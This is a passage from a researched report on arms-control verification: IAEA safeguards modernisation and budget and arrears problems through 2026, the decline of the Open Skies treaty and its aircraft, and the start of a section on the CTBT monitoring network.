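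From 2019 to 2023, the agency worked on the judgement itself. Experts from member states, including Russia, helped it define a model secret plant with standard processing times, so that analysts would no longer make their own assumptions. By June 2025, the agency had used the revised method for 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell. Governments still have to trust the agency on some of this, because its instructions for setting the targets are internal.

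### New laboratories and software

The agency also had to replace ageing facilities. Its Seibersdorf laboratory dated from the 1970s. The laboratory gained a clean room for environmental samples in 1996, about a year late, but the building where staff handled plutonium and uranium samples was wearing out. The agency built a new nuclear material laboratory and extended the environmental one. The project took about five years, finished in 2015 and cost roughly €80 million.

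A software programme called MOSAIC (Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology) followed from 2015 to 2018 and cost about €41 million. It replaced decades-old systems for storing and analysing safeguards data with more secure ones. The agency paid for both projects from its regular budget and voluntary contributions by member states.

Smaller tools change more gradually. Inspectors used to remove many of the agency's metal seals and send them to Vienna for checking, and are now replacing them with seals they can check on the spot. The agency has also nearly finished switching to a new generation of surveillance cameras. The IAEA analysed more than 400 satellite images in a year, according to an IAEA (2015) fact sheet, and acquired more than 2,800 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

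### What set off each reform and how long it took

Iraq's hidden programme was the main trigger for environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol. The agency collected its first baseline samples about five years after the discovery. The protocol took six years to write, and in the 29 years since, it has reached 140 states with comprehensive agreements.

The small quantities protocol was revised without a scandal. The agency's own staff pointed out the weakness and the Board fixed the text in 2005, but 13 states still had the old version twenty years later. Integrated safeguards and the state-level concept came from staff and expert advisers, who wanted to use their new information and save inspection effort. The laboratories and software were also renewed without a scandal, because managers could see them ageing. Once funded, those projects took three to five years.

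The number of governments that had to agree explains these differences better than the size of the shock. The agency moved fastest when it could act under existing law or needed only money. It waited decades for changes that each state had to sign, even modest ones such as the revised small quantities protocol.

Without Iraq, governments would probably not have accepted visits to undeclared buildings. But the agency could use the opportunity only because its legal texts left room for new techniques and its safeguards agreements had no fixed end date. Inspections could therefore continue during the six years it spent negotiating. Voluntary membership also helped because no single government could block the protocol for the others, though it let the states of most concern stay out.

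### New reactors, remote monitoring and AI

Some new reactors don't suit current inspection methods. At an ordinary reactor, inspectors count large fuel assemblies. A pebble-bed reactor holds its fuel in many thousands of small balls that move through the core. In some molten salt reactors the fuel is a liquid, so inspectors would face the same kinds of measurement errors as at reprocessing plants. A floating reactor can move between inspections. The agency is trying to persuade designers to plan for cameras, seals and measurements before they build. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, describes a training day on new reactor designs at the agency's 2026 safeguards symposium.

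Spent fuel repositories, such as the one Finland is building, raise another problem because inspectors cannot easily go back and measure fuel sealed deep underground. The agency has to be sure what is in each container before it is buried, and must then keep an unbroken record of the site.

Remote monitoring saves a lot of travel. In January 1996, two cameras and an electronic seal in a Swiss vault began sending data to Vienna by satellite. The fact sheet with the sampling figures lists 137 facilities under remote monitoring. In Ukraine, these systems have helped the agency keep track of nuclear material at plants that inspectors could not easily reach during the war, but they work only while the host country leaves them connected.

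More cameras also mean more pictures to review. By mid-2025, the agency had authorised image-recognition software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The software greatly reduces the time inspectors spend reviewing surveillance pictures. But if inspectors come to look only at the pictures it flags, a cask that the software misses could go unnoticed, so the agency will have to keep testing the software as plants change. The agency has also introduced a chatbot that runs on its own computers, mainly for administrative work.

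All this equipment will need replacing in turn. In June 2025 the safeguards department had about 55,600 items in use, which had cost more than €259 million. From the late 2020s, the department expects replacements to cost more than IAEA members have contributed in the past. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) leaves €28.2 million of the whole agency's capital needs for 2026 unfunded.

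## 1985–2026: Frozen budgets and late payments at the IAEA

The IAEA struggles to replace its equipment partly because its members have barely increased its budget, after inflation, since the 1980s. Some members also pay late, which can leave the agency temporarily short of cash even when its budget is large enough.

### How members set the budget and share the bill

The IAEA plans its work two years at a time. *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, by Mayhew and Kirsten, describes how members agree on the budget. The director general sends them a draft early in the year before each two-year period. A working group negotiates over it, with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. A budget committee meets in May, the Board of Governors makes its recommendation in June, and the General Conference of all members votes in September.

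The agency's statute still requires a yearly vote, so members then negotiate again over the second year, usually to adjust for inflation. An amendment would allow two-year budgets, but two-thirds of the members must accept it. By July 2023 only 61 of 178 had done so, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024).

The regular budget comes almost entirely from assessed contributions, which members are legally bound to pay. The agency sets each member's share using the UN's principles, so large and rich economies pay the most. The United States and China together owe 45 percent, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 Korea Times column by two safeguards specialists, one of whom was chief of staff to two of the agency's directors general.

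For decades, poorer members paid less than their normal share of safeguards costs, an arrangement called shielding. The NPT obliged many developing countries to accept inspections, and in 1971 the IAEA's members agreed to relieve them of part of the expense. Richer members covered the difference. If a group of poorer countries would normally have owed €10 million and shielding excused them from €6 million, the richer members had to pay that €6 million on top of their own shares.

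Shielding probably made inspections easier for poorer countries to accept. It also left richer members to pay most of any increase in safeguards spending, which gave them a reason to resist increases. In 2003 the General Conference agreed to phase shielding out, starting in 2006. The richest of the shielded countries had seven years to move to full payment, and the least developed had 25. On that timetable, only the least developed countries were still shielded in 2026, and their shielding ends in about 2031.

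### From zero real growth to zero nominal growth

In the 1970s the IAEA's budget grew faster than prices, because the NPT kept adding countries and plants to inspect. Safeguards became the agency's largest programme late in that decade. The main Western payers had been meeting since the 1960s in an informal alliance, the Geneva Group, to hold down the costs of international organisations with fast-growing memberships. In the 1980s the group began to insist on zero real growth, which lets budgets rise only with inflation, for every organisation in the UN system, whatever its work.

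In 2003, the IAEA's members made an exception and agreed to increase the budget in real terms from 2004, mostly for safeguards. Afterwards they went back to holding it down, and by 2019 the director general, Yukiya Amano, was telling them that they had cut it in real terms.

Zero real growth protects a budget only if members accept the true rate of inflation. In 2022 prices rose much faster than the agency had expected, and it calculated that it needed 11.6 percent more money in 2023 to keep up. A special session of the General Conference approved 6.6 percent, which left the agency with about 4.5 percent less than zero real growth would have given it.

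For 2026 and 2027 members went further and agreed to zero nominal growth, as the CTBTO's members did. The regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. The IAEA had asked for increases of 3.8 percent a year to cover rising prices, and puts the loss over the two years at €51.0 million. About €17 million of that falls in 2026 and €34 million in 2027, because the 2027 budget lacks both years' increases. If prices rise as the agency assumed, its 2027 budget will buy about 7 percent less than its 2025 budget did.

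A longer freeze would be hard to reverse. After ten years of 3 percent inflation, €442.1 million would buy only what €329 million buys today. Members would have to raise the budget by 34 percent (1.03¹⁰ is about 1.34) to restore its original purchasing power. A government that had voted for ten freezes in a row would probably consider that increase extravagant.

### Spending and workload

The figures below compare the agency's spending with some of the demands on it.

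| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget, excluding capital | €341.7 million (2014) | €436.1 million (2026) |
| Safeguards part of that budget | €131.0 million (2014) | €171.4 million (2026) |
| IAEA members | about 160 (2015) | 180 (2025) |
| Satellite images for safeguards | over 400 a year (2015 fact sheet) | over 2,800 (2025) |
| Planned work without regular funding, including capital | about €150 million (2023) | €187.6 million (2026) |

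Safeguards take 39 percent of the 2026 budget, about the same share as in 2014. Spending on them rose by 31 percent in those twelve years, but most of the increase only matched inflation. Meanwhile, the agency had to safeguard more nuclear material and more plants. It says both were at record levels in 2025 and expects them to grow quickly, since many governments have promised to help triple the world's nuclear power capacity.

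A flat budget does not prove that safeguards have decayed. Inspectors can visit some countries less often than they used to, and cameras that send pictures to Vienna save them many trips, so 10 percent more spent fuel need not require 10 percent more inspectors. The last row of the table is more worrying, because it shows the cost of work the agency considers worth doing but its regular budget does not cover. The agency has to find donors for this work or leave it undone. Some of it is for other programmes, such as nuclear safety.

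### Why the payers want restraint

The large payers do not call the IAEA's work unimportant. In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), European Union member states called for further savings to offset the growing demand for the agency's services. They accepted another frozen budget for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus". The agency also acknowledges in its budget documents that many governments are short of money at home.

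This argument has some merit, because pressure on the budget has produced savings. When it planned for 2022 and 2023, the agency found savings of €10.7 million a year, mostly in staff and travel costs. For the next two years it abolished the equivalent of 27.9 full-time support posts, partly by automating office work, and created 10.1 professional ones. It also absorbed about €4.8 million a year in higher energy bills. Its managers might not have looked as hard for savings without a limit on the budget.

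The large contributors also have good reason to want a fixed limit on the budget. The United States and China together pay nearly half of the bill but have two of the 180 votes in the General Conference, so without a limit the majority could vote for programmes at their expense.

But the savings are getting small compared with the cuts. For 2026 and 2027 the agency found €4.4 million in new efficiencies, less than a tenth of the €51.0 million it lost to the freeze. Staff account for about 74 percent of its operating costs, and travel and equipment for about 4 percent each, so it cannot save much more without cutting staff. The European Union accepted the freeze but said that repeated freezes are real cuts that the agency cannot sustain without harm to its work.

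The Group of 77 (2026), which negotiates for developing countries, objected to the freeze but also wants a budget that gives equal importance to safeguards, safety and the promotion of peaceful nuclear technology. Promotion includes cancer treatment and farming projects, which many of the group's members value more than inspections. Mayhew and Kirsten say this balance is the usual sticking point in the negotiations. A country that wants more money for safeguards may therefore have to pay for more development aid as well, which makes an increase even harder to agree on.

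### Inspectors who leave after a few years

Most of the money goes on staff, so the agency's employment rules matter as much as its equipment budget. Its statute requires it to keep permanent staff to a minimum. It normally limits professional staff, including inspectors, to about seven years, though it keeps some people longer.

If the IAEA applied a seven-year limit to all its inspectors and hired at a steady rate, a seventh of them would leave every year, and those in post would have three and a half years' experience on average. Some disputes last longer than seven years. At the Japanese plant where plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, eight years passed between the start of production in 1988 and the end of the clean-up, so an inspector who arrived at the start would have left before it was over. Good records help the next inspector, but they are a poor substitute for someone who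 remembers how the operator explained the first discrepancy.

Rotation has benefits too. It brings in people with recent technical training and opens up posts for countries that have few nationals on the staff. The Group of 77 wants the agency to hire more people from developing countries, especially in senior positions. That would be difficult if the present staff stayed until retirement.

The agency also has to offer terms that attract good candidates for a short career. At the end of 2022 it expected to owe €360.9 million for former staff's health insurance and had set nothing aside. It pays these bills from each year's regular budget and has begun to limit the cost. The European Union supports savings on staff benefits but has said it hopes the insurance changes will not make it harder to recruit and keep people.

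### Voluntary money

Voluntary contributions, which members give on top of their dues, fill part of the gap. In 2025 they made up 34.7 percent of the agency's €708.2 million revenue, according to the Group of 77. They had fallen by 5.1 percent in a year. This decline of about €13 million accounted for most of the €16 million drop in the agency's total revenue, and donors had no obligation to make it up.

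Voluntary contributions helped pay for the new laboratories at Seibersdorf and the MOSAIC software. Since 1977, member states have also run support programmes that develop instruments and train staff for safeguards. There were 23 in 2023. A donor can act as soon as its own government approves, whereas an increase in assessed contributions requires a bargain among 180 countries. Without voluntary money, the IAEA would probably lose some of these tools.

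The main objection to voluntary funding is that it gives donors too much influence. In their Korea Times column, the two specialists point out that some governments insisted on small budgets and then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. The United States is one of the largest donors. A US government spending schedule, OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, lists $95 million for the IAEA in an account used for voluntary contributions. A government can usually specify what its donation is for, whereas it shares control over its dues with every other member.

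The objection is stronger for the agency's priorities than for particular inspections. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, the regular budget has to pay for the inspections themselves, so a donor should not be able to buy an inspection of its rival. Voluntary money can support things like research and training, where its influence is more gradual. If donors pay to develop better instruments for enrichment plants but not for reprocessing plants, inspectors will eventually be better at finding cheating at enrichment plants, even though nobody decided that reprocessing mattered less.

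Voluntary funding can also become permanent by default. In March 2002 the agency set up a fund to help countries protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. It considered four designs, two of them with compulsory payments, and chose a voluntary fund with no target for each country. Some members expected assessed contributions to replace it eventually, but members have never reached a consensus to make that change. In May 2026 the European Union was still complaining that this work relied too heavily on donations.

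### When the dues arrive late

The IAEA pays salaries every month but depends on a few large payments that can arrive at almost any time of year. Dues are payable within 30 days of the bill, but the agency does not count a member as in arrears until the following 1 January. A member can lose its vote only if it falls more than two years behind. The Korea Times column credits this penalty with preventing long defaults, but the penalty does little to stop a member from paying its whole share eleven months late.

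If the agency spent its budget evenly over the year, and the United States and China paid in December while everyone else paid in January, the other members' 55 percent would last until about the middle of July. The agency has proposed increasing its reserve, the working capital fund, to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. Even that would cover spending only until mid-August.

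Such a shortage was once rare. When the agency nearly ran out of money in September 2023, its director general, Rafael Grossi, said the only comparable case had been in 1995. Members owed more than €200 million, and 44 percent of them, including major donors, were in arrears. "We will grind to a halt," he warned, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. The US ambassador let the agency use some American money "in a creative way" to get through the month. Members then paid, and the agency's finances were sound throughout 2024.

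The recovery did not last. In November 2025 Grossi told the Board of a serious cash shortage caused by late dues. EU members had all paid in full, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). In May 2026, unpaid contributions to the regular budget stood at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026), the European Union called the increase unprecedented and praised the agency for using 99.8 percent of its 2025 budget. Spending that much of the budget is a sign of good planning, but it left almost nothing over.

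In June 2026 Grossi warned the Board that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not paid for the year, including some of the largest contributors, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). The two specialists writing in The Korea Times blamed the United States and China. They argued that delays on this scale amounted to bullying and could give the two countries undue influence over the agency's work.

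### What happened after mid-August 2026

The agency did not shut down. Its inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September, and in November it told members it was ready to resume its other work in Iran at short notice, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (Liechtenstein, 2026). It is unclear whose payments kept the agency running past August. The Korea Times column still described the financial crisis as ongoing in September and said the uncertainty might force the agency to reschedule or drop planned work.

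The United States also remained behind on its payments to other organisations. In August it planned to pay $850 million of the roughly $5 billion it owed the United Nations, after demanding sweeping reforms in return for its support, according to *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (Amiri and Lee, 2026). By November the organisation that checks the ban on chemical weapons was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid US dues, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). It was considering pausing its work to destroy banned munitions in Syria.

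Washington openly used its money as leverage over the United Nations, but there is less evidence that it wanted something specific from the IAEA. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, points to a contradiction in US policy more generally, since the State Department had itself identified two agencies facing limits on their US funding as directly advancing American national security. A monitoring body can therefore run short of cash even when its largest contributor says it wants the work done.

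Members also had trouble agreeing on what the IAEA should do. The General Conference normally adopts five broad resolutions that guide the agency's staff on nuclear technology, safeguards, safety, security and technical cooperation. Russia's mission in Vienna said on Telegram that delegates had failed to agree on any of the five in September 2026, according to *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. The report relied on the mission's post, so this is Russia's account of what happened.

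The conference did adopt at least one resolution, Egypt's call for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, according to an Egyptian foreign ministry announcement reported in Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026). If the Russian account is right, the failure does not affect inspectors' right to enter plants, which comes from each country's safeguards agreement. But the staff would have to set priorities for a shrinking budget without new instructions from members, and governments that dislike those priorities could more easily argue that nobody had approved them.

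## 1992–2026: Open Skies loses its aircraft, its common rules and its largest members

Open Skies members have to buy and maintain their own observation aircraft, or borrow one, whereas the IAEA buys its inspection equipment from a common budget. When the United States left in November 2020, its two aircraft, both from the 1960s, often broke down, and the country was in a long dispute with Russia over where each side could fly.

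### How an observation flight works

President Dwight Eisenhower suggested mutual overflights to the Soviet Union in 1955, but Nikita Khrushchev refused because he thought the Americans would use them for spying. George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and 25 states from both sides of the Cold War signed the Open Skies treaty in March 1992.

Each member must accept a yearly quota of flights and may make the same number itself. According to SWP, a foreign-policy research institute in Berlin, the quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and two for Portugal. A member can use at most half of its quota over any one country, so the United States and Russia could each fly over the other 21 times a year. The members divide the next year's flights by consensus in a commission that meets in Vienna.

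*The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block, 1999), a history for the US defence agency that ran the American flights, describes the procedure. If Canada wanted to photograph air bases in western Russia while Russia was still a member, it had to give at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival, but it did not disclose the route at that stage. When the aircraft landed, Russian inspectors had up to eight hours to check it and its cameras. The Canadians then handed over their flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. Russia could ask for changes because of weather or safety, but, as SIPRI notes, it could not declare a base off limits. The Canadians had to finish within 96 hours of arriving.

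Russian escorts sat in the aircraft throughout the flight. Afterwards the two sides processed the film together or watched each other do it, and Russia received a copy. Every other member received a report on the flight and could buy the pictures. The host could also require the visitors to use its aircraft.

The day's warning gave the host time to cover sensitive equipment, but not to hide an airfield or a missile site. *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (Spitzer, 2018) therefore describes the flights as a way to watch fixed installations and how they change over the years, rather than fast-moving operations.

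### Cameras that could see 30 centimetres

NATO countries wanted cameras that could pick out details 15 centimetres wide. The Soviet side wanted a limit of 30 centimetres, and the treaty adopted it. At that resolution, analysts can tell a tank from an artillery piece but cannot see the details of an antenna.

A camera picks out smaller details the lower it flies, so certification sets a minimum height for each camera to keep it within the treaty's 30-centimetre resolution limit. Crews photograph black and white bars on the ground from different heights. If a camera can just separate bars 30 centimetres wide from 2,000 metres, crews must not use it below that height. Other members send experts to the tests, and every delegation that attends has to sign the certificate, so any of them can delay another member's new camera by refusing to sign.

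The treaty also allowed infrared cameras and radar, which would have let crews work at night and through cloud. By 2020, 28 years after the signing, no member was using either.

### From wet film to digital

The treaty could take effect only after 20 states had ratified it, including every state that had to accept eight or more flights a year. The United States ratified in 1993, but Russia, Belarus and Ukraine had still not done so in late 1998. The treaty entered into force on 1 January 2002, almost ten years after it was signed. Signatories held trial flights in the meantime, and the United States took part in 77 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Flights Begin*. Russia made the first official flights in August 2002, over the United Kingdom and Germany.

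As Spitzer points out, commercial aerial photographers began replacing film with digital cameras in 2000, so the members' equipment was going out of date before the treaty entered into force. Members could not switch to digital cameras until they had agreed how to work out the minimum height for using one. The commission adopted rules for digital cameras in May 2010. A month later Rose Gottemoeller, a senior US State Department official, told a review conference that film was "no longer adequate". She also said that the United States had to renew its aircraft within a decade or its flights would stop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Eyes Improved Open Skies Gear*.

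Russia was the first to switch to digital cameras. It had one certified in 2014, after American objections had delayed it for much of 2013, and began digital flights that July. The United States hired a contractor in 2016 to fit digital cameras to both of its aircraft within three years for $36.6 million. In April 2020 one aircraft was still in testing and the estimated cost had risen to $43.9 million, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet*. That aircraft was out of service until the other members certified it again, which left the United States with one aircraft that used film cameras. The United States left the treaty that November without having flown a digital mission.

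Some of the delay was political. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2016 that he would love to deny Russia the better pictures its digital cameras produced. *GOP Takes Aim at Surveillance Treaty* (Reif, 2018) describes how Congress then made money for the American cameras conditional on assurances that the United States had penalised Russia for its violations and that the new cameras would provide better images than the Pentagon could buy commercially. The second condition was hard to meet on sharpness alone, because the treaty's limit of 30 centimetres was also about the best that commercial satellites could do.

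The dispute over equipment resumed in September 2018, when Russia presented two new Tupolev aircraft for certification. Every delegation except the American one signed the certification. Eight days later the United States announced that it was ready to sign, but it never explained the delay.

### The two American aircraft

The US Air Force converted three old weather-reconnaissance jets for Open Skies between 1992 and 1996, at a cost of about $62 million. It soon put one in reserve to save money. The other two, OC-135Bs, flew most of the American missions. One of them had entered military service as a transport in April 1962, according to AIN's *US Air Force Retires Last Open Skies Aircraft* (2021).

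The U.S. Air Force's budget paper *Arms Control Implementation* (2019) reports that crews completed an average of 65 percent of their Open Skies missions between 2007 and 2017. The engines, fuel system, landing gear, generators and airframe caused most of the breakdowns. Manufacturers had stopped making some of the parts, and operating costs were rising, although the paper gives no figure for them. According to maintenance records cited in The National Interest's *Air Force OC-135 Planes Used to Monitor Russian Forces*, the two aircraft broke down on 36 of 132 flights, or 27 percent, in the year to July 2016.

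Old aircraft could still be reliable. Russia flew them too, yet Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told a senator in 2018 that Russia and the other members typically completed all their missions, according to Quartz's *Russia is flying reconnaissance across America*. The decay was an American problem, and it meant the United States got less from the treaty. At the American completion rate in 2017, 64 percent, a country allowed 16 flights over Russia would complete about ten.

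Mattis wanted to stay in the treaty and buy new aircraft. The administration asked for $222 million to replace the OC-135Bs. The House voted to remove the money, but Congress later approved it with conditions. The Air Force planned to sign a contract in February 2020 for two small airliners and have them ready for certification in 2022. In March 2020 the Pentagon put the contract on hold until the government decided whether to remain in the treaty.

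After the withdrawal, an official told The Wall Street Journal that the two aircraft were "really old and cost-prohibitive for us to maintain". The Air Force sent them and their cameras to a scrapyard in Arizona in 2021. *U.S. Open Skies Aircraft Destined for Scrapyard* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reports that the Air Force had spent $41.5 million on new digital sensors for the aircraft in the 2020 fiscal year.

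### Kaliningrad

The first of the two main disputes with Russia concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory of about 15,000 square kilometres between Poland and Lithuania. The treaty set a maximum flight distance of 5,000 kilometres for western Russia, with no separate limit for Kaliningrad. In 2014 a Polish crew used this allowance to fly back and forth over the territory for several hours. Russia had to close the airspace to other traffic and complained about the cost. It then limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres.

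Russia had no right to limit the distance of flights over Kaliningrad unilaterally, because members must agree on any change to the rules. But the limit was not extreme, since the treaty allowed only 600 kilometres over the Czech Republic, which is about five times as large. Russia claimed that crews could still photograph 77 to 98 percent of Kaliningrad. The United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Alaska and Hawaii.

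Russia let an American, Estonian and Lithuanian team exceed the limit in February 2020, and the US ambassador called the flight "very cooperative". *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that other US officials were unimpressed, and that one said Russia treated its legal obligations more like guidelines or options. Both views were reasonable, since one longer flight eased the problem but did not restore the rule.

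### The Georgian border and the year without flights

The second dispute was harder to solve because it was about whether two breakaway regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, belonged to Georgia. Russia recognised them as independent states in 2008, but no other member did. Open Skies bars flights within ten kilometres of the border of a non-member country, and Russia argued that this rule applied along the two regions' borders. In May 2010 it rejected an American and Romanian flight plan on these grounds.

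The other members lost few pictures because of the restriction, since cameras can photograph a ten-kilometre strip from outside it. But a government that accepted it would have seemed to concede that Georgia had lost the regions. In 2012 Georgia stopped all Russian flights over its territory, a step the treaty did not provide for either.

The two countries had cooperated until then, and Russia had flown over Georgia once a year from 2004 to 2011. In October 2017 Russia insisted on flying over Georgia in 2018. Georgia refused, and because the commission needed consensus on the whole list of flights, no member could make any of its regular flights that year. Crews flew only training flights, except for a special mission in December that all the countries involved agreed to after Russia and Ukraine clashed in the Kerch Strait.

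Air & Space Forces Magazine's *OC-135 Open Skies* attributes the lack of American flights that year to Russia's violations. Spitzer and SWP blame the deadlock over Georgia. Their explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why countries with no part in the American complaints stopped flying too. The lapse ended in October 2018, when Russia dropped its request and the members agreed on flights for 2019.

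The consensus rule had already kept the commission from making any decisions from January 2011 to July 2012, because Greece and Turkey disagreed over whether its agenda should mention Cyprus's application to join. The rule protected each member from unwelcome changes, but it also let a dispute between two countries stop everyone's inspections.

### Why the United States and Russia left

The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 22 May 2020 and left the treaty on 22 November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited the restrictions in Kaliningrad and near Georgia. He also said that Russia appeared to be using its flights to pick out targets in the United States and Europe for precision weapons. Another official admitted that using the flights this way was "not a violation per se" and would not give details. A former head of the US Navy's missile programme had told Congress in 2016 that the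 flights added little to what Russia could learn by other means.

Pompeo offered to reconsider the withdrawal if Russia complied fully. The United States never claimed that the violations had defeated the treaty's purpose, a claim that could have allowed it to suspend its duties immediately. SWP concludes that the decision to withdraw owed more to the Trump administration's distrust of multilateral agreements than to the violations. The violations were real but years old, and the longer Kaliningrad flight suggests that Russia was willing to bargain over at least one of them.

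Russia stayed for another year and set conditions. *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Russia wanted the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not pass pictures of Russia to Washington and would allow flights over American bases in Europe. The treaty already restricted the pictures to members, but most other members were American allies, and Russia could no longer fly over the United States in return. Several members rejected the request.

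In January 2021 Russia began the legal process of leaving, but said it would reconsider if the new US president, Joe Biden, rejoined the treaty. Biden had criticised the US withdrawal, but in May his administration decided against returning, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. President Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal law in June (Isachenkov 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*), and Russia's membership ended on 18 December.

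### Whether satellites had made the flights obsolete

The Trump administration also argued that the treaty had outlived its usefulness. Marshall Billingslea, the administration's arms control envoy, said anyone could download commercial satellite pictures "in a matter of seconds". Officials added that satellites provided the pictures more cheaply, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. says it’s pulling out of Open Skies surveillance treaty* (2020).

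Critics replied that the administration contradicted itself by calling the pictures obsolete while claiming that Russia gained valuable secrets from them. This criticism is only partly fair, because Russia has fewer reconnaissance satellites than the United States and the same flight could therefore be worth more to Russia. But if commercial pictures were good enough to replace the flights, Russia could buy or download them too.

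Satellites could probably replace most of the pictures adequately for American intelligence. They need no permission and give the other side no 24-hour warning, although their orbits are predictable. But aircraft could fly under clouds and follow a chosen route. A former US official told Reif and Bugos that this made it easier to photograph long stretches of Russian railway and learn how Russia might move nuclear warheads. The flights also helped American inspectors preview sites they would visit under New START.

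The claim was weaker for the allies. Two Hamburg researchers warned in a report quoted by The Moscow Times (2021) that most European members had no reconnaissance satellites. The Pentagon offered to explore giving the allies more pictures, but Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, pointed out that Washington would first have to declassify them, which takes time. The allies would also depend on what the United States chose to show them.

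Satellites were weakest as a source of shared evidence. Vaddi expected Russia to dismiss commercial satellite images as doctored or biased. Russian officers had helped take each Open Skies picture of Russia and received a copy, so Moscow could not easily call it a forgery. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Western members made about twenty flights over western Russia and Ukraine in a few months, and Mattis later called the pictures "a key visual aid" in talks with allies and Russia. But the unarmed aircraft could not enter the war zone, and other members refused Russia's offer of flights over Crimea because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian.

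### Whether worn-out aircraft caused the American exit

The poor condition of the OC-135Bs does not by itself explain the US withdrawal. The Pentagon already knew about the problem in 2018, and it wanted to replace the aircraft and stay in the treaty. Congress had approved the money. While the new aircraft were being built, American crews could have joined allies' flights, as they were already doing in early 2020. Russia also left, although it had modern cameras and two new aircraft.

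But leaving the treaty would let the government avoid most of a $222 million purchase of replacement aircraft, and it would lose only two unreliable ones. The Arms Control Association reported that three Republican senators mentioned the replacement cost when they urged Trump to withdraw in March 2020. They could not have used this argument if the Air Force had replaced the aircraft soon after Gottemoeller's warning in 2010.

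Opposition to the treaty also contributed to the wear on the aircraft. The National Interest describes a campaign of several years by House Republicans to undermine the treaty by denying the flights money. They did not win every vote, but the delays kept the old aircraft in use, and the breakdowns then made the treaty look like a bad deal.

### What the remaining members still fly

The 32 remaining members can no longer fly over Russia or the United States, which were the main reasons for having the treaty. They share three aircraft, according to the Spanish Defence Staff's *The Spanish Verification Unit Participates in an ‘Open Skies’ Observation Flight* (2025). Romania and Germany each provide one equipped with digital cameras. Turkey's still uses film, fifteen years after the commission adopted rules for digital imaging.

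In July 2025 a team led by Portugal flew the Romanian aircraft 711.5 kilometres over Bosnia and Herzegovina and took 600 pictures, mainly of military sites. Bosnia had flown over Germany and the Benelux countries two months earlier. It also chaired the treaty's fifth review conference in Vienna that October (Karimkhanov 2025, *Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna*).

The German government's latest annual arms control report, *Jahresbericht Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026), lists eight flights that Germany carried out in 2025 and four by other members in which it took part. Seven of Germany's eight flights were over NATO allies, and the other was over Georgia. NATO members used to agree not to fly over one another, to save their flights for Russia and a few other countries outside the alliance. The flights over allies keep crews in practice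 and preserve the procedures, but they reveal little that the participants could not have learned by asking.

Germany lost its first Open Skies aircraft in a mid-air collision in 1997, and its parliament did not approve the money for a new one until 2015. Engineers then spent 26 months converting an Airbus A319, according to 50 Sky Shades. Germany chose the A319 partly because it could reach the Asian part of Russia. The plane was due to enter service by mid-2021, which turned out to be when Russia was completing its decision to leave the treaty.

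## 1996–2026: The nuclear test monitoring network ages before its treaty takes effect

The Open Skies treaty is still in force, but its members can no longer fly over the two countries they most wanted to watch. The United States, Russia and China all host sensors for the nuclear test ban, even though that treaty is still not in force.

### Thirty years of preparation

The CTBT cannot take effect until all 44 countries that took part in the last stage of the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. Any one of the nine can keep the treaty from taking effect for the 178 countries that have ratified it.

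The negotiators wanted the sensors to be working on the day the treaty took effect, so in November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build them. The commission and its staff, usually called the CTBTO, are still preparing for the treaty to take effect. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 monitoring stations and 14 laboratories, or 307 of the 337 planned facilities.

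The ban already has some legal force. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers said that any test would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty", which signatories must not do even before it takes effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

The provisional status also makes it harder to get equipment into host countries. The CTBTO relies on agreements with these countries to import equipment free of tax and customs duty, but only 42 of the 89 have such an agreement in force. In the others, replacement parts are more likely to get stuck at the border.

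### From an explosion to a national capital

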